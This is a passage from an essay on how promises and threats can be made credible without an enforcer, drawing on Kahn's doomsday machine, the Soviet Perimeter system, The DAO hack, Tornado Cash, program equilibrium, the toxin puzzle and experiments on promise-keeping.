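Ukraine could not easily have kept the nuclear weapons. It would have needed time and money to gain control of them, and Russia and the United States both wanted them gone. But Ukraine could enforce part of the deal itself. Under an agreement signed in January 1994, Russia sent fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power stations while Ukraine sent warheads to Russia, so Ukraine could have stopped sending warheads if the fuel had stopped coming. It could not enforce Russia's promise to respect its borders in the same way, because that promise had to last long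 after the last warhead left in 1996.

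## The Soviet launch system and Ethereum's DAO: commitments handed to machines

Russia's promise to Ukraine failed partly because enforcing it depended on other governments choosing to act. A machine makes no such choice, and nobody can bribe or frighten it. If a promiser could hand enforcement to an irrevocable mechanism, a device or program that runs as set and that even its maker can't later stop or change, the promiser's strength might not matter.

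The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn described the most extreme device of this kind in his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War*. In *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014), an excerpt reprinted by *Air Force Magazine*, the United States spends about $10 billion to bury a device that can kill everyone on Earth and connect it to a computer and hundreds of sensors around the country. If, say, five nuclear bombs explode on American soil, the computer sets off the device. The president doesn't have to decide, with the country already in ruins, whether revenge is worth ending the world. A Soviet leader who knows this has a strong reason not to attack.

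Kahn then imagined a more ambitious version, in which the United States would write a detailed criminal code for the Soviet Union and program the computer to blow up the world after any violation. But the Soviets would rush to build their own machine and publish their own code, and the first paragraph of each code would probably forbid the other side from building a doomsday machine.

Kahn thought no government should build either version, and was surprised that everyone he asked agreed. According to a Hudson Institute summary of his book, he wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, unlikely to go off by accident and controllable. The doomsday machine does well on the first four but leaves nobody able to intervene if deterrence fails. He also objected to putting a person in charge of the button, because a few individuals would then hold the power of life and death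 over the whole world.

A rough calculation shows how a deterrent can make attacks much rarer and still increase the expected harm. Suppose a country faces a 1% chance of nuclear attack each year, and count the harm from an attack as 1. The machine cuts that chance to 0.1%, but an attack now kills everybody on Earth, which we might count as 20. The expected harm doubles, from 0.01 to 0.02 a year, even if the machine never goes off by mistake. If a false alarm set it off once every thousand years on average, the expected harm would double again.

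### A threat that leaves something to chance

Kahn's machine makes a terrible response certain, whereas Schelling studied threats that make one only possible. In a threat that leaves something to chance, the person making the threat takes a step that might lead to disaster and does not fully control whether it will. For example, a man in a rowing boat who wants his companion to row cannot credibly threaten to drown them both, but he can rock the boat, and the companion may start rowing before it tips over.

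Suppose one state seizes a border town from another. The town is worth 20 to the state that took it and 50 to the state that lost it, and each would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war. The state that lost the town can't credibly threaten certain war, because it would lose 1,000 over a town worth 50. But it could send troops to the edge of the town, where a frightened officer or a misread radar signal might start a war that neither government wanted.

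| Chance that the troops' arrival leads to war | Expected loss to each state | Does the occupier leave? | Is the other state willing to run the risk to recover the town? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | No | Yes, but it wouldn't work |
| 3% | 30 | Yes | Yes |
| 10% | 100 | Yes, if it believed the threat | No |

With these numbers, any risk of war between 2% and 5% is high enough to frighten the occupier and low enough for the victim to accept. The lower limit is the town's value to the occupier divided by the cost of war, and the upper limit is its value to the victim divided by the same cost. If the occupier valued the town more than the victim did, no level of risk would meet both conditions.

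The victim doesn't have to announce that it will start a war, since one may start without its choosing to. Chance therefore partly replaces an enforcer. But the danger exists only because neither side fully controls its own soldiers and equipment, and war can still break out after the occupier has decided to leave.

### Perimeter

Soviet leaders in the 1970s worried that a surprise American attack could kill them before they could order a counterattack. Their engineers built a system called Perimeter, often known as the Dead Hand, to send the order even if that happened. In *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (1993), the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair used interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system to reconstruct how it worked. His article and later accounts suggest the following sequence.

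1. In a crisis, the General Staff, the highest military command, switches the system on by sending a radio station part of the code that unlocks the missiles.
2. Sensors register signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as flashes of light, tremors and sudden changes in air pressure.
3. The station loses contact with the General Staff.
4. A small crew in a protected bunker can then launch special command rockets.
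5. For about 30 minutes the rockets fly over the missile fields and broadcast the order to fire. The missiles launch even if their own crews are dead.

The Soviets tested the last steps on November 13, 1984. A rocket launched from Kapustin Yar, in southern Russia, relayed the order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to a test range on the Kamchatka peninsula. American intelligence tracked both launches, which were 40 minutes apart and looked like an ordinary test. Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand* dates the start of active duty to 1985.

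Sources disagree about how much the crew had to decide. In Blair's account, the crew carries out "certain mechanical procedures" and the rest is automatic. HFUnderground's *Dead Hand System*, a page on a radio hobbyists' wiki, describes the system as giving launch authority to whoever is on duty in the bunker. David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009) supports the second version, reporting that the Soviets considered a fully automatic system and rejected it.

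The Soviets had good reason to keep people involved. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning satellite reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Perimeter would not have reacted to that mistake alone, because its sensors detected explosions rather than approaching missiles. Still, a RAND study of accidental nuclear war treats a false indication from Perimeter as one of its three main scenarios.

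The crew made the threat less certain as well as less dangerous. According to Beudot, three duty officers staffed the bunker. If the system worked as planned, they would have to help kill millions of people on behalf of a government that no longer existed. Nobody would be left to punish them for refusing, so the Soviet commitment still lacked an enforcer.

Perimeter didn't bind the Soviet leaders while they were alive, either. They chose when to turn it on, and according to the HFUnderground page, it would shut down if contact with the General Staff continued and no further sign of attack came for roughly 15 minutes to an hour. The threat became hard to revoke only once everyone with the authority to revoke it was dead. That was enough for the Soviets, whose problem was more that they might lack the time to retaliate than that they might lack the will.

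The system was also secret, like the doomsday machine in Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), so it did little to deter anyone. Blair's article brought Perimeter to wide public attention in 1993, after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

The secrecy makes more sense if the Soviets were partly trying to restrain themselves. The journalist Nicholas Thompson reported in *Wired* in 2009 that some of the people who worked on Perimeter saw it this way. A leader who sees a doubtful warning on radar may feel he has to launch at once, before he loses the chance. With Perimeter switched on, he can wait to find out whether the warning is real. This works as long as he trusts the system himself, even if the Americans don't know about it. Because the explanation comes from participants looking back, it is hard to tell how much this idea influenced the decision to build Perimeter.

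Russia no longer keeps the system secret. In July 2025 the former president Dmitry Medvedev alluded to the Dead Hand during an online quarrel with President Trump, who responded by announcing that he was moving two nuclear submarines.

The United States relied on people to do a similar job. Blair writes that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, some American commanders had authority to order nuclear retaliation if they lost touch with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions at home.

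### The DAO

Perimeter's makers could switch it off. In 2016, investors in The DAO (short for decentralized autonomous organization) thought they had a stricter commitment. The DAO was an investment fund made of programs on Ethereum, a network of computers that keep identical copies of a public ledger, or blockchain. Anyone can add such a program, called a smart contract, which holds Ethereum's currency, ether, and pays it out by fixed rules. Investors would vote on projects and the code would release the money, with no manager who could steal it. Under the fund's published terms, the code took priority over any English description of it.

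The DAO raised more than $150 million in May 2016. On June 17, an attacker began to drain it. An investor who wanted to leave could request his share from the fund's program, which sent the ether before reducing his balance. The attacker wrote another program that repeated the request each time ether arrived, collecting the same share again and again before the balance changed. Morris (2016), in *Blockchain-based Venture Capital Fund Hacked for $60 Million*, put the loss at about a third of the fund.

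An anonymous writer claiming to be the attacker published an open letter arguing that the attack wasn't theft, because the code allowed it and the investors had agreed to the code. The argument was quite good on the fund's own terms.

The developers said they would return the money, but as Fortune (2016) explained, no authority had the power to do so. Volunteers calling themselves Robin Hood used the same flaw to take much of the remaining ether before the attacker could. The fund's rules kept the attacker from spending the stolen ether for several weeks. Ethereum's developers first planned an update that would freeze it, but dropped the plan when they learned the update would leave the network open to attack.

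The remaining option was a hard fork, a change to Ethereum's rules that takes effect only for people who install new software. In *To fork or not to fork*, Wilcke (2016) wrote on behalf of the Ethereum Foundation that no single body, including the foundation, could make the decision. He announced that a vote would settle whether Geth, the most widely used Ethereum software, would adopt the fork by default. Each vote counted in proportion to the voter's ether. Osterrieder's (2025) lecture slides put the result at 87% in favour. The votes represented only about 5.5% of all ether.

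On July 20, at block 1,920,000 of the ledger, the new software moved about 12 million ether, including what Robin Hood had rescued, into a contract from which investors could reclaim their money, without anyone having to find the attacker or ask for the ether back. Buterin (2016) reported in *Hard Fork Completed* that roughly 85% of miners, the people whose computers added new blocks, had switched to the new version and that investors had already recovered about 4.5 million ether.

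Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder, also told users how to stay on the old version. A minority did, arguing that they had been promised a ledger that people could not rewrite, even after a theft. Their network, now called Ethereum Classic, still runs, and the fork did not take away the attacker's ether there.

The fund's code had worked exactly as written, but the people who ran Ethereum agreed to keep a different ledger. They had much the same reason to move together as subjects have to recognize the same king, because ether is worth little on a network that nobody else uses. Any miner could change the setting in Geth, but it still mattered because miners could use it to predict what the others would probably do. The Block's *Here's how Ethereum's governance was reshaped after The DAO attack* uses Buterin's term "social layer" for the people who uphold the network and set its priorities.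 Together they were Ethereum's strongest actor, and they released themselves from the code when it produced a result most of them disliked.

A promise in code can still bind one user or company very firmly, even if it binds a large majority acting together much less. Most people who lose money through a coding error have no hope of persuading a whole network to rewrite its history. In November 2017 a user accidentally destroyed a piece of code that hundreds of Ethereum wallets relied on, freezing about 514,000 ether, a larger loss in dollars than the DAO theft. The owners asked for a rescue, but a vote the next April went against them, and there was no fork.

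### Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash's developers also gave up control of their programs, and then the United States government tried to shut down the service. Tornado Cash hides where ether came from. For example, a user sends 100 ether to a shared pool and gets a secret code that lets anyone holding it withdraw the same amount to a different address. If thousands of people use the pool, an observer can't easily match withdrawals to deposits. This helps thieves as well as people who want privacy, such as a donor to Ukraine's war effort who feared Russian hackers.

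The developers of Tornado Cash put it on Ethereum in 2019 and could at first update the pools that held users' money. In 2020 they held a public ceremony with more than 1,100 participants and permanently gave up that power. In August 2022 the US Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list because North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money. Americans could no longer legally deal with it, but the pools kept running. Judge Don Willett observed in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024) that even the North Koreans could still withdraw their money.

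Willett was writing for a federal appeals court, which ruled in November 2024 that the Treasury had exceeded its powers. The law let the government block foreign "property". The court reasoned that property has to be something a person can own, and that the pools didn't qualify because nobody could change them or keep others out of them. A lower court had compared the pools to vending machines. Venable's *A Legal Whirlwind Settles* (2025), a law firm's account of the case, gives the appeals court's answer that a vending machine has an owner.

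The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Notice* (2025), filed with the trial court, states that the department took Tornado Cash off its sanctions list on March 21, 2025. The department left one of the developers, Roman Semenov, on the list. In August a New York jury convicted another, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. Mayer Brown's *The Tornado Cash Trial's Mixed Verdict* (2025) reports that the jury could not agree on the more serious charges of conspiring to launder money and violate sanctions. A Dutch court had already sentenced a third developer, Alexey Pertsev, to more than five years in prison for money laundering.

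The developers' commitment survived a conflict with the strongest state in the world. They had given up the keys, so Storm had no way to close the pools and prosecutors gained nothing by ordering him to. This protected the users' access much better than it protected the developers, since prosecutors could still put Storm on trial.

The government could still make the service less useful. A pool hides its users only if there are many of them, and sanctions frightened law-abiding users away. By late 2022 most new Ethereum blocks came through intermediaries that left out transactions with sanctioned addresses, so Tornado Cash users often had to wait for someone willing to include theirs. The court called the pools unchangeable, and under Ethereum's ordinary rules they are, but the coalition that reversed the DAO theft could presumably remove them if enough of its members wanted to.

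### Programs that read each other

The pools' code is public, so a user can check in advance what the pools will do. Moshe Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) applies this idea to players who choose computer programs to act for them. Suppose two companies play the game below once. Each can cooperate or defect, and the first company's payoff is listed first in each pair.

| | Second company cooperates | Second company defects |
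|---|---|---|
| First company cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First company defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the other company does, each earns more by defecting, so both defect and get 1. They have no later rounds in which to punish each other.

Now suppose each company hands in a program, and each program receives the text of both before choosing. The first company submits this program: *if the two texts are identical, cooperate; otherwise, defect.* If the second company submits the same one, both programs cooperate and each company gets 3. If it submits anything else, the first program defects and the second company gets at most 1. Neither company can gain by changing its program, so this is an equilibrium. Tennenholtz proved that programs can support a wide range of outcomes in a single round, much as the folk theorem shows for games repeated forever.

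Matching texts exactly is fragile, because two companies that both want to cooperate will defect if one program contains an extra space. Caspar Oesterheld proposed a sturdier program in 2019. It cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5%. The rest of the time it simulates the other program playing against it and copies the result. If both companies use it, each simulation starts another until one eventually cooperates outright, and the others copy it in turn. Against a program that always defects, it cooperates only 5% of the time, so the defector earns an average of 1.2 instead of the 3 it could have earned by cooperating.

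All of this assumes that the program a company shows is the one that will run. If the first company could show the cooperative program and then replace it with one that always defects, it would get 5 and leave its partner with 0. Tennenholtz's game rules out this swap, but outside the model somebody has to collect both programs and run them unchanged. On Ethereum the network does this. If one company owned the only computer, the other would have to trust it to run the programs as published.

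### What an irrevocable mechanism needs

A machine can take an enforcer's place only if its maker cannot disable, replace or bypass it. Others must also be able to inspect it, and its errors must be tolerable.

| Device | Who could still stop or get round it | Who could inspect it | What an error could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn's doomsday machine | Nobody, if it worked as planned | The enemy, if the maker allowed it | Kill everyone |
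| Perimeter | The General Staff while it survived, then the crew | Almost nobody outside the Soviet Union | Start a nuclear war |
| The DAO | Most of Ethereum's users and miners together | Anyone | Lose the investors' money |
| Tornado Cash pools | Most of Ethereum's users and validators, who have replaced the miners | Anyone | Lose or lock up deposits |
| Tennenholtz's programs | Whoever runs them | The other player | Turn cooperation into defection |

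These requirements can conflict, because anyone who can correct a machine's mistakes can usually also stop it from carrying out an inconvenient promise. The investors in The DAO recovered their money because the commitment was weaker than its terms suggested. Even a complete view of the code may mislead. Thousands of people could read The DAO's code before the theft, and few saw the flaw. Some smart contracts also contain a way to replace their own rules. Bloomberg Law's *'Smart Contracts' Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* describes the common arrangement, in which users deal with a "proxy" contract that holds their balances and follows instructions kept in a second contract. Whoever controls the proxy can point it to new instructions.

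The requirement that the maker be unable to stop the machine is a limit on the maker's power. Suppose a state controls a river and promises a fixed share of the water to its neighbour downstream. It builds an automatic gate that releases the right amount every day. The state could gain 40 by keeping the water for itself, which it could do by wrecking the gate, replacing its controls or digging a canal round it. The promise holds if the cheapest of these options costs at least 40.

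| Situation | Wreck the gate | Replace the controls | Dig a canal | Cheapest way out | Does the promise hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As built | 80 | 60 | 25 | 25 | No |
| The neighbour buys the land the canal would cross | 80 | 60 | 70 | 60 | Yes |
| The state's engineering costs then fall by half | 40 | 30 | 35 | 30 | No |

A stronger gate would not have helped in the first row, because the state could go round it. In the last row the gate is the same, but its maker has become better at building things. The state may also fear the neighbour's army if it damages the gate, in which case the promise still depends partly on an ordinary enforcer. A machine can bind the strongest actor only if breaking or avoiding it remains too difficult even for that actor. Some machines may meet this test for a while, as a burnt bridge does when the enemy is an hour away, but a state with years to work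 on the problem has a better chance of finding a way out than Xenophon's soldiers had.

The gate only has to measure a flow of water, and Perimeter's sensors had a similarly narrow task. A promise of restraint is much harder to turn into instructions. Russia promised not to use economic pressure to control Ukraine, but no sensor can distinguish such pressure from an ordinary dispute over the price of gas. Kahn's criminal code for the Soviet Union would have needed a precise entry for every forbidden act, and the Soviets could have looked for an act it left out, as the attacker found something The DAO's programmers had missed.

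Carrying out a threat may take only one weapon, but preventing a powerful state from harming its neighbour means controlling every weapon it has or could build. If only its missiles were locked, it could still attack with tanks. Some proposals for AI would put locks in chips or have AI systems refuse certain orders, which could prevent more kinds of harm than a gate or a missile lock. But the state might still own the factory that makes replacements, and could build them without these restrictions.

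## The toxin puzzle: keeping one's word by resolve or by values

The neighbour downstream wanted a gate because the state upstream might change its mind about the water. A promiser who could resolve to keep his word, and count on doing so, would need neither a gate nor an enforcer. *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes a case that tests whether anyone can do this by will alone.

A billionaire offers a man a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, he intends to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make him painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will check his intention. If he passes, the money will be in his account by ten in the morning, hours before he is due to drink, and he may keep it even if he then decides not to drink.

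The man would happily be ill for a day to become a millionaire. His trouble begins when he thinks ahead to the afternoon.

1. By then the money will either be in his account or not, and drinking can't change which.
2. Drinking would make him ill and gain him nothing.
3. He will therefore leave the toxin alone.
4. He knows all this tonight, and he can't intend to do something he knows he won't do.
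5. The scanner finds no intention, and he gets nothing.

He can't avoid this problem by intending to drink now and planning to change his mind later, because someone with that plan doesn't intend to drink. His son suggests a contract that would give all his money to the political party he likes least if he fails to drink. Schelling's house buyer used much the same device, but the billionaire's terms forbid outside incentives and hypnosis.

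Kavka allows that a promise to oneself might work for an odd person who takes pride in never releasing himself from one. Most people can release themselves, as Hobbes said. Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, argues that a promise to oneself does not solve the puzzle. Kavka's own explanation is that intentions resemble beliefs. A reward for intending to drink doesn't supply a reason to drink, just as a reward for believing that the moon is made of cheese doesn't help anyone believe it.

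The puzzle works even with an imperfect scanner. Wapner (2024) puts the accuracy of current lie detection at roughly 70% to 80%. At 70%, a man who really intended to drink the toxin would have a 70% chance of the million, compared with 30% for a man who lied about his intention. Having the intention would be worth $400,000 more on average than lying, but a man who wanted the money still couldn't form it.

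### Parfit's hitchhiker

The philosopher Derek Parfit described a similar problem with a person in place of the scanner. A man's car breaks down at midnight in the desert, and he persuades the only other driver to stop. He has no money with him but promises a large reward if the driver takes him home. When he lies, his blushes or tone of voice always give him away, and he never does anything he believes will be worse for him. Once he was home, paying would be a pure loss, so he wouldn't pay. He knows this, so the driver can tell that his promise is a lie and leaves him in the desert.

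Philosophers call this case Parfit's hitchhiker. The man is much like Schelling's kidnap victim, except that the driver can read him and neither tells the other a secret. Hobbes's point about release doesn't apply, because the man would owe the reward to somebody else, but he still has no incentive to pay.

An honest man would have got home and paid the reward. Some philosophers conclude that paying must be rational, even once he is safely home. Others keep the ordinary calculation of consequences but say that a decent person includes more in it, such as the guilt he would feel if he didn't pay.

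### Resolute choice

McClennen (1993), in *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules*, defends keeping one's word by resolve by comparing three ways of dealing with one's future self. A myopic sailor plans to row past the Sirens, then stops when he hears them. A sophisticated sailor predicts that he will stop and has himself tied up. A resolute sailor adopts the best plan and carries it out, provided the facts turn out as he expected. McClennen is thinking of people whose preferences change along the way, not people gripped by something like an addictive drug.

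The resolute sailor saves the cost of the rope and keeps his hands free for emergencies. McClennen extends the argument to two people with a game in which one player, A, moves first.

| What happens | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| A doesn't start the joint plan | 3 | 3 |
| A starts, B joins in, A finishes the plan | 4 | 4 |
| A starts, B joins in, A takes advantage of B | 5 | 1 |
| A starts, B protects herself, A does the same | 2 | 2 |
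| A starts, B protects herself, A carries on regardless | 1 | 5 |

If A recalculates at the last move, he will take 5 instead of 4. B expects this and would protect herself, leaving them with 2 each, so A never starts and they get 3 each. If B knows that A is resolute, they get 4 each. McClennen also reads the first row as the result of paying a third party to hold A to the plan. On that reading, A's resolve keeps him to the plan without that payment.

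McClennen argues against a principle he calls separability, which requires a person to choose at each point as he would if he faced the remaining options for the first time. The hitchhiker would not give a large sum to a stranger who asked out of the blue, so by this principle he should refuse to pay the driver too. McClennen replies that people who follow the principle do worse by their own standards and so have a reason to stop following it.

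He admits that the case for resolve is weaker for someone who doubts his own ability to choose rationally. His two-person argument also assumes ideal conditions, in which each player is rational and can anticipate the other's reasoning. This is a large assumption, because resolve gains A nothing unless B knows about it.

### Gauthier's trustworthy farmer

Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, describes two farmers whose crops ripen a week apart. Both would do better if they helped each other harvest. But the farmer whose crops ripen first is about to sell up and move to Florida, so he gains nothing by returning his neighbour's help once he has received it. If he always does what is best for him at the time, he can't sincerely promise to help. His neighbour is a good judge of sincerity, so both harvest alone.

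Gauthier thinks this farmer has misunderstood what rationality requires. The farmer cannot choose both to make a sincere promise and to break it, because making it sincerely means intending to keep it. He can choose only between harvesting alone and exchanging help, and exchanging help is better. Gauthier therefore judges a way of deliberating by all its effects, including the offers it makes possible. A farmer who deliberates well will make the promise and then consider only actions compatible with it, provided that keeping it leaves him better off than if he had never made it.

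By this standard it is rational to drink the toxin. Gauthier points out that a sensible person would agree to spend the night strapped to a couch with a tube in his mouth, if a timer releasing the toxin at eight in the morning were the only way to win the million. Deciding to drink it would surely be better, since he could win the same million without spending the night strapped down.

Gauthier calls someone who lives by this rule a constrained maximiser. As Darwall (2022) explains, people who keep mutually beneficial agreements will often do better than people who always pursue their own advantage, because others will make agreements with them. A constrained maximiser cooperates only with people disposed to do the same.

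The result then depends on whether others can tell trustworthy people from cheats. Gauthier assumes that people are translucent, meaning that others can judge their character better than by guessing, but not perfectly. We can work out how much better than guessing they must do by using the payoffs from the game of the two companies: 3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 to a defector whose partner cooperates. Suppose that everyone else is trustworthy and cooperates only with people who seem trustworthy. They recognize a trustworthy newcomer with probability p and mistake a cheat for one with probability q. A newcomer they turn away gets 1.

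- A trustworthy newcomer expects 3p + (1−p), or 1 + 2p.
- A cheat expects 5q + (1−q), or 1 + 4q.

Trustworthiness is an advantage if p is more than twice q. People as accurate as Wapner's lie detectors would meet this condition, comfortably at 80% accuracy (0.8 against 0.2) and narrowly at 70% (0.7 against 0.3). If some of the others are cheats, the trustworthy newcomer will sometimes lose to them, so p has to be even higher.

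*Constrained maximization reconsidered* (Franssen, 1994) argues that even with limits on these values, Gauthier's case may work only for one rational actor who joins a population of simple rule-followers. The calculation above makes that assumption. Gauthier later moved further from the usual theory. A review of *Rational Deliberation* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes his late view that a theory based on cooperation should replace it.

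### The bomb and the coconut

Parfit accepted that trustworthiness might be worth having but denied that this made every trustworthy act rational. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001), he imagines two people on a desert island, each able to read the other. One tries to enslave the other by repeatedly threatening to set off a bomb. The second man protects himself by becoming someone who ignores threats, and for a time this works. Then, just after a rescue party lands on the beach, the first man carelessly threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut.

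Refusing the coconut would be absurd, although it follows from a disposition that was worth acquiring and may already have saved the man's life. Gauthier could say that one should act on a disposition only while having it is still an advantage. Parfit replies that Gauthier could then no longer defend many of the promises he wanted to defend. Trustworthiness is an advantage while people are negotiating. But if one could later break a promise quickly and in secret, and expected no new bargain, it would be better to stop being trustworthy for just long enough to break it.

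Parfit also reports Shelly Kagan's objection to an early version of Gauthier's argument. That version began from the ordinary theory of self-interest and concluded that, under this theory, we should believe Gauthier's theory instead. Kagan objected that if the ordinary theory is true, Gauthier's is false, and if the ordinary theory is false, it hardly matters what we should believe according to it.

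These objections seem to me to refute the claim that keeping such a promise must always serve the promiser's interests. They don't settle whether people can in fact become trustworthy, or whether trustworthy people would keep their word once doing so no longer benefited them.

### A plan whose purpose is spent

Michael Bratman, a philosopher who studies planning, thinks resolve makes sense in some cases and not in others. His *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (2009) compares the toxin with an ordinary temptation. A pianist dines with a friend before each night's performance. He has decided to stop at one glass of wine because a second would spoil his playing, but when the friend offers a second, he would rather have it.

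Bratman asks how the person would feel at the end of the plan. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare divide this test into two conditions: he would be glad to have kept to the plan, and he would regret having dropped it. The pianist passes, since at the end of the evening he will be glad that he refused the wine. The toxin drinker fails, since if he leaves the vial alone, he will spend the evening healthy and rich, with nothing to regret. He won the money by intending at midnight to drink the toxin, so drinking it now serves no purpose of his.

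In *Bratman on Intending*, Alberts explains the test as a middle course between pure resolve and pure sophistication. Bratman thinks a purely resolute person can't respond to his own later judgment, while a purely sophisticated one gives in to temptations he ought to resist. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman similarly defends the habit of leaving settled plans alone but limits it to avoid "rule-worship", the mistake of following a useful rule where it plainly does no good.

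The promises in the earlier cases look more like the toxin case than the wine case. Philip II already had the bankers' money when repayment fell due, and Ukraine's last warhead had left long before Russia invaded. A self-interested ruler would have no reason to regret breaking such a promise if he faced no penalty.

Richard Holton puts more weight on the decision not to reconsider. In *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009), he describes a resolution as an intention that someone forms to resist desires he expects to have later. Temptation tends to change people's judgment as well as their desires, so a smoker who reopens the question with a cigarette in front of him will probably find good reasons to smoke it. It can therefore be rational for him not to reopen it. The hitchhiker might likewise hand over the money by treating the matter as settled.

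Hinchman (2017) asks why an earlier decision should determine what is rational for someone to do now, if that person would abandon it on reflection. He criticizes both Holton and Bratman and suggests that people who commit themselves expect to be "swept along" by a story they are living out. Whatever the right explanation, a smoker who has resolved to quit can avoid reconsidering more easily than a government can, because ministers and generals review old commitments as part of their jobs, and one of them will eventually point out that a promise is no longer useful.

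### Anger and guilt

In *Passions Within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank gives the second kind of answer, in which feelings change what the promiser stands to gain. In one of his examples, the owner of a $200 briefcase would lose $300 in earnings by spending a day in court if somebody stole it. A calculating owner would therefore let the thief go, and a thief who knows this steals the briefcase. An owner known for losing his temper would go to court anyway, so the thief leaves his briefcase alone.

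Guilt can make promises credible, just as anger can make threats credible. If the hitchhiker owes $1,000, and cheating the driver would make him feel as bad as losing $1,500, he will pay. He needs no special theory of rationality to do so. Guilt here meets Hobbes's test for punishment because it outweighs the gain from breaking the promise, and no one has to impose it. Frank argues that feelings like these make good commitments because people can't easily switch them off or fake the blushes and facial movements that go with them.

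In *The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation* (1993), Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested how well strangers could predict one another's behavior. People talked in groups of three for up to half an hour, then privately played a prisoner's dilemma with each of the others and predicted what the others would do. Of the players they expected to cooperate, 81% did, and of those they expected to defect, 57% did, compared with a defection rate of about 26% among all players.

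So they learned something from half an hour of conversation. But because they expected most people to cooperate, they judged about 60% of the defectors to be cooperators, compared with 89% of the actual cooperators. In the calculation above, an honest player does better than a cheat only if p is more than twice q. Here p was about one and a half times q, so with those payoffs a cheat would have done better in that group.

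### Promises in the laboratory

*Covenants With and Without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) takes its title from Hobbes's remark about covenants. Groups of eight students repeatedly decided how much to invest in a shared resource that, like a fishery, paid everyone less when they overused it. In some groups, players could talk but could not enforce what they agreed. In others, they could pay a fee to fine another player. The table shows the results when players had the larger of two budgets, as a share of the most a group could have gained from the resource.

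| What the group could do | Share of the possible gain | After fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | 21% | 21% |
| Talk once | 55% | 55% |
| Talk repeatedly | 73% | 73% |
| Fine each other without talking | 37% | 9% |
| Talk once and choose to allow fines | 93% | 90% |

Groups that could make agreements but not impose fines did much better than Hobbes's remark suggests. Groups that used fines without an agreement lost more to the fines than they gained from them, and ended up worse off than groups that could neither talk nor fine. Groups with both an agreement and fines did best, but they had chosen the fines themselves, so they may have been more cooperative to begin with. The players also had equal power to fine one another, which makes the experiment better evidence about promises between equals than about promises between a ruler and a subject.

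In *Promises and Partnership* (2006), Charness and Dufwenberg studied a single promise with no later rounds. Player A could stop the game, leaving both players with $5 each, or trust player B. If A trusted him, B could take $14 and leave A with nothing, or take $10 and give A a five-in-six chance of $12 and a one-in-six chance of nothing. So if A got nothing, A couldn't tell whether B had cheated.

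When B could send A a written message beforehand, 67% of the Bs chose the cooperative option, compared with 44% without messages. Messages also raised the share of As who trusted B from 56% to 74%. Many of the messages contained promises, which B could have broken in secret for an extra $4.

Charness and Dufwenberg thought the Bs felt guilty about disappointing people who expected them to cooperate. Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, separated this guilt from the wish to keep one's own word. Players chatted in pairs, and then he gave half of them new partners. These players could read what someone else had promised their new partner, who didn't know about the switch and so had equally high expectations. About 73% of players cooperated when they had made a promise to their partner themselves, and about 54% did when someone else had made it. People seem to care about keeping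 their word as well as about what others expect of them.

A temptation of $4 is small, but van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler (2012) studied much larger ones in the British television game *Golden Balls*. At the end of each show, two contestants secretly chose whether to split a jackpot or steal it. The jackpots averaged more than $20,000, and about 53% of contestants chose to split. Contestants cooperated less often when the jackpots were large, and they knew that millions of viewers would see their choice.

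Experiments like these can refute the claim that nobody keeps promises without a penalty, but they can't show how much temptation people would resist. A player who would give up $5 to avoid guilt will turn down a $4 gain from breaking a promise, but nobody knows how much guilt would grow if the gain were a province. The players had also learned to keep promises in societies that punish people who break them, and they returned to those societies after the session.

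### A promiser who needs nobody's trust

Even if values can make someone keep a promise, the recipient has to know this beforehand and be able to count on it after the promiser gains power, which may also change his character. Gauthier's argument gives a promiser who has gained power little reason to stay trustworthy, because the reward for trustworthiness is other people's cooperation, which he now needs less.

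Suppose an actor becomes strong enough to get more than 1 when others refuse to deal with him, and the other payoffs stay the same. The table shows how large the chance p must be, as a multiple of q, for him to do better by being trustworthy. It also shows whether 80% accuracy, which makes p four times q, is enough.

| What he gets without a partner | p must be more than | Does trustworthiness pay at 80% accuracy? |
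|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times q | Yes |
| 2 | 3 times q | Yes |
| 2.5 | 5 times q | No |
| 3 | No multiple is enough | No |

In the last row, he gets as much alone as he would by cooperating, so he gains nothing by having a good character, even if others can read it perfectly. If he keeps his promises, it is because he values keeping them.

Bendahan and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, tested what power does to people who start with such values. Leaders divided money between themselves and their followers, and could take more for themselves by choosing options that shrank the total. In the first study, with 478 participants, leaders with more followers or more freedom over the payouts chose these options more often. The second study followed 240 participants over repeated decisions. Those who had scored as more honest beforehand behaved better at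 first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power.

The leaders were choosing whether to be fair rather than whether to keep a promise, and having a few followers in a laboratory gave them only a little power. Still, a recipient who had relied on the honesty test would have been right about the first decisions and too hopeful about the later ones. But DeCelles and colleagues (2012), in *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?*, found that feeling powerful made people more selfish if being moral mattered little to their sense of themselves, and less selfish if it mattered a lot.

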